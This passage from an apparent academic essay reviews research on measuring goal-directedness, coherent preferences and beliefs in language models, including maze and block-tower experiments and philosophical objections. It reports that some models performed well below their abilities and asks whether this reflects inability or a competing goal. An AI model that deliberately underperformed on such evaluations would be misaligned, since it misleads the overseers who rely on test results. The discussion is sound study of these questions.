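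The models ranked in a similar order across the four tasks, and in a broadly similar order when Everitt and colleagues measured how persistently each one rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the scores reflect something fairly general about each model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its abilities.

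"Unwilling" may still be the wrong word for some of these failures. A model could be good at each step but poor at working out how the steps fit together, which would be another kind of inability. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although the prompt had to include a reminder that their first arrangement of blocks might not be the best. They also found that the longer texts in the larger tasks were not the main reason the Gemini models did worse.

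The models may have been pursuing more than one goal. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained them to keep their answers short and finish quickly. If a model is also trying to finish quickly, taking fewer measurements can be an efficient way to build a reasonably tall tower. The test measures only how fully a model pursues the goal in its prompt, so a low score doesn't show whether the model had a competing goal or just stopped too soon.

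### Coherent preferences and beliefs

None of these tests requires a model's preferences to be coherent as a whole. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested coherence directly by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

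If a model chose between each pair of outcomes at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, but fewer than 1% did in the largest models. A single numerical value for each outcome, with some noise, also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time.

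This is good evidence that large models state coherent preferences, but weaker evidence that they pursue what they prefer. A model can name a painting without making any effort or giving anything up. The preferences of larger models were also more alike, and Mazeika and colleagues think this is probably because the models learned from overlapping text. A model that learned a ranking from its training text could repeat it coherently without trying to bring anything about. Conversely, an observer can predict most of GPT-OSS-20B's moves through a maze without knowing how it ranks parrots and paintings.

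Interpreting a choice also requires some idea of what the agent believes, as Davidson's umbrella example shows. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a model answers different questions as if from a single belief. They used 500 cases from each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result. They asked the model 16 questions about each case, some calling for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

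Smolin and Wilder represented a model's belief about each case as a single number between 0 and 1. They estimated this number from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

Smolin and Wilder also worded the same decision in different ways. They told models to act when the probability exceeded one third, told them that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered them a bet that would gain two points or lose one. The wording should make no difference, but weaker models changed their behaviour with it, and often needed a higher probability to act when the action was a bet. These shifts were systematic, so an observer could learn to predict them. They were largely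 absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds were compared in detail.

The study shows that a capable model's decisions can depend on a stable belief and on the benefits and drawbacks it has been told to consider. The prompts specified how good or bad each outcome was, so the results don't show that the model has preferences of its own among the outcomes.

### Stones, black holes and kinds of cheese

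In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections use variations on the mouse example. In one, a stone that craves cheese replaces the mouse. The stone can't move, so its best strategy for getting cheese looks the same as doing nothing in particular. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it moves. A mouse that collects black holes would behave like one that moves at random.

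MacDermott and colleagues' measure handles both cases. They prove that an agent scores 0 for any outcome it can't affect, so the stone scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this but think the proof may not apply to the black hole, depending on how we set up the problem. The formula gives 0 there too, provided that the goal concerns only falling into the hole. If every action leads to the same result, a noisy chooser with that goal picks among them at random, so assuming the goal predicts actions no better than chance.

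Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so every way of behaving is equally goal-directed. That would be a problem if the score measured how much of a goal the agent had, but MacDermott and colleagues treat it as a measure of evidence, and say that a lack of evidence is not necessarily a lack of goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues' formula doesn't give a misleading answer either, because it divides 0 by 0 and so is undefined. The sensible response is to change the situation by moving the mouse to a place where it could escape the black hole and seeing what it does, as in Heider's procedure with the particle.

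The objection about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or cheese now but not tomorrow. We can always add another detail and get a slightly different goal. Similarly, GPT-OSS-20B's goal could be to reach the marked square, to reach it by the shortest route, or to write the moves that a good maze-solver would write.

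Experiments can rule out some of these descriptions. In the infant choice task, swapping the toys separates the goal of reaching a particular toy from the goal of reaching a particular place. The useless key provides a similar test for the language model, since an agent whose only goal was to reach the square by the shortest route should ignore it. Further tests can always make finer distinctions, but an observer needs only those that affect her predictions in the situations she will meet. If people will use a model in new situations, however, it is hard to know in advance which distinctions will matter.

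Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the measures assume a single agent. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. This limits the formal measures, but it doesn't show that there is no goal-directedness to measure. Infants seem to expect a chaser to catch its target, presumably without solving a game between the two.

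They argue that looking inside the agent doesn't solve these problems, because different systems can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not identify which task a network had learned from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. But Arghal and colleagues probed the activations of a single model as it worked on a maze, and found the approximate position of the goal. The classifier experiment therefore shows that raw weights can be hard to interpret, but it doesn't show that internal evidence is useless.

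Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. This seems right about the measures, but it doesn't make the results subjective. Once we have chosen a goal, a set of situations and a rival explanation, which hypothesis better predicts the agent's behavior is a matter of fact. Because we make those choices, we should state them when we report a score. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers make their assumptions clear.

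### Whose goal it is

Every goal in the maze and block experiments came from the prompt. That doesn't settle whether the model had the goal or only carried out someone else's instructions, because an agent can get a goal from another person. When a passenger gives a taxi driver an address, the driver has the goal of getting there and will go round a closed road to do it. That goal changes when the next passenger gives a different address, while some of the driver's other goals, such as earning a living, stay the same.

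Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025) offers a way to apply this to language models. Smolin and Wilder quote their formulation of interpretationism, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. Dennett's view is closely related. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald explain that interpretationism grounds such attitudes in patterns of behaviour as a whole, so each attitude need not correspond to a particular internal state. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers both internal representations and dispositions to act.

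On the interpretationist view, we first have to decide which system we are trying to predict. The candidates include the model with its trained weights, the model together with the text of one conversation, and the model while it plays a particular role. The prompt alone is not a candidate, because it takes no actions.

Suppose we told GPT-OSS-20B to go to the key and ignore the goal square, and it did. "It wants to reach the goal square" would still be a good hypothesis about the model with the original prompt, but a poor one about the model in general, for which "it does what the prompt asks" would predict more. If it instead drifted towards the goal square despite the new instruction, we would have some reason to attribute that goal to the trained model. MacDermott and colleagues similarly allow an agent's goal to depend on its instructions in their measure. An agent that goes left or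 right as instructed may look aimless to an observer who can't see the instructions.

Roles also make it harder to attribute goals to a language model. A model prompted to play a miser may refuse every request for money, and we could predict this from the miser's goals. We could also predict an actor's behaviour on stage from the character's goals, but those goals would tell us little about what the actor does after the play. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that some of a language model's character traits mirror the preceding interaction. A goal that appears only in certain conversations may therefore belong to a role, while one that persists across many roles is a better candidate for a goal of the model.

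More than one of these attributions can be true, because they predict different ranges of behaviour. The interpretationist view leaves some cases undecided, since it sets no threshold for how good a prediction must be. It also requires more than goal attribution in the minimal sense, since an observer could expect the maze agent to go round a new wall while doubting that it wants anything.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's beliefs depend on the individual conversation. They had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for several separate probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. So two copies of a model can start from the same question and reach different beliefs. Researchers could test goals the same way by giving several copies of an agent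 one vague instruction, letting each reason separately, and then continuing from each piece of reasoning several times. If copies continuing from the same reasoning pursued more similar outcomes than copies continuing from different reasoning, some of the goals would have formed during the conversation.
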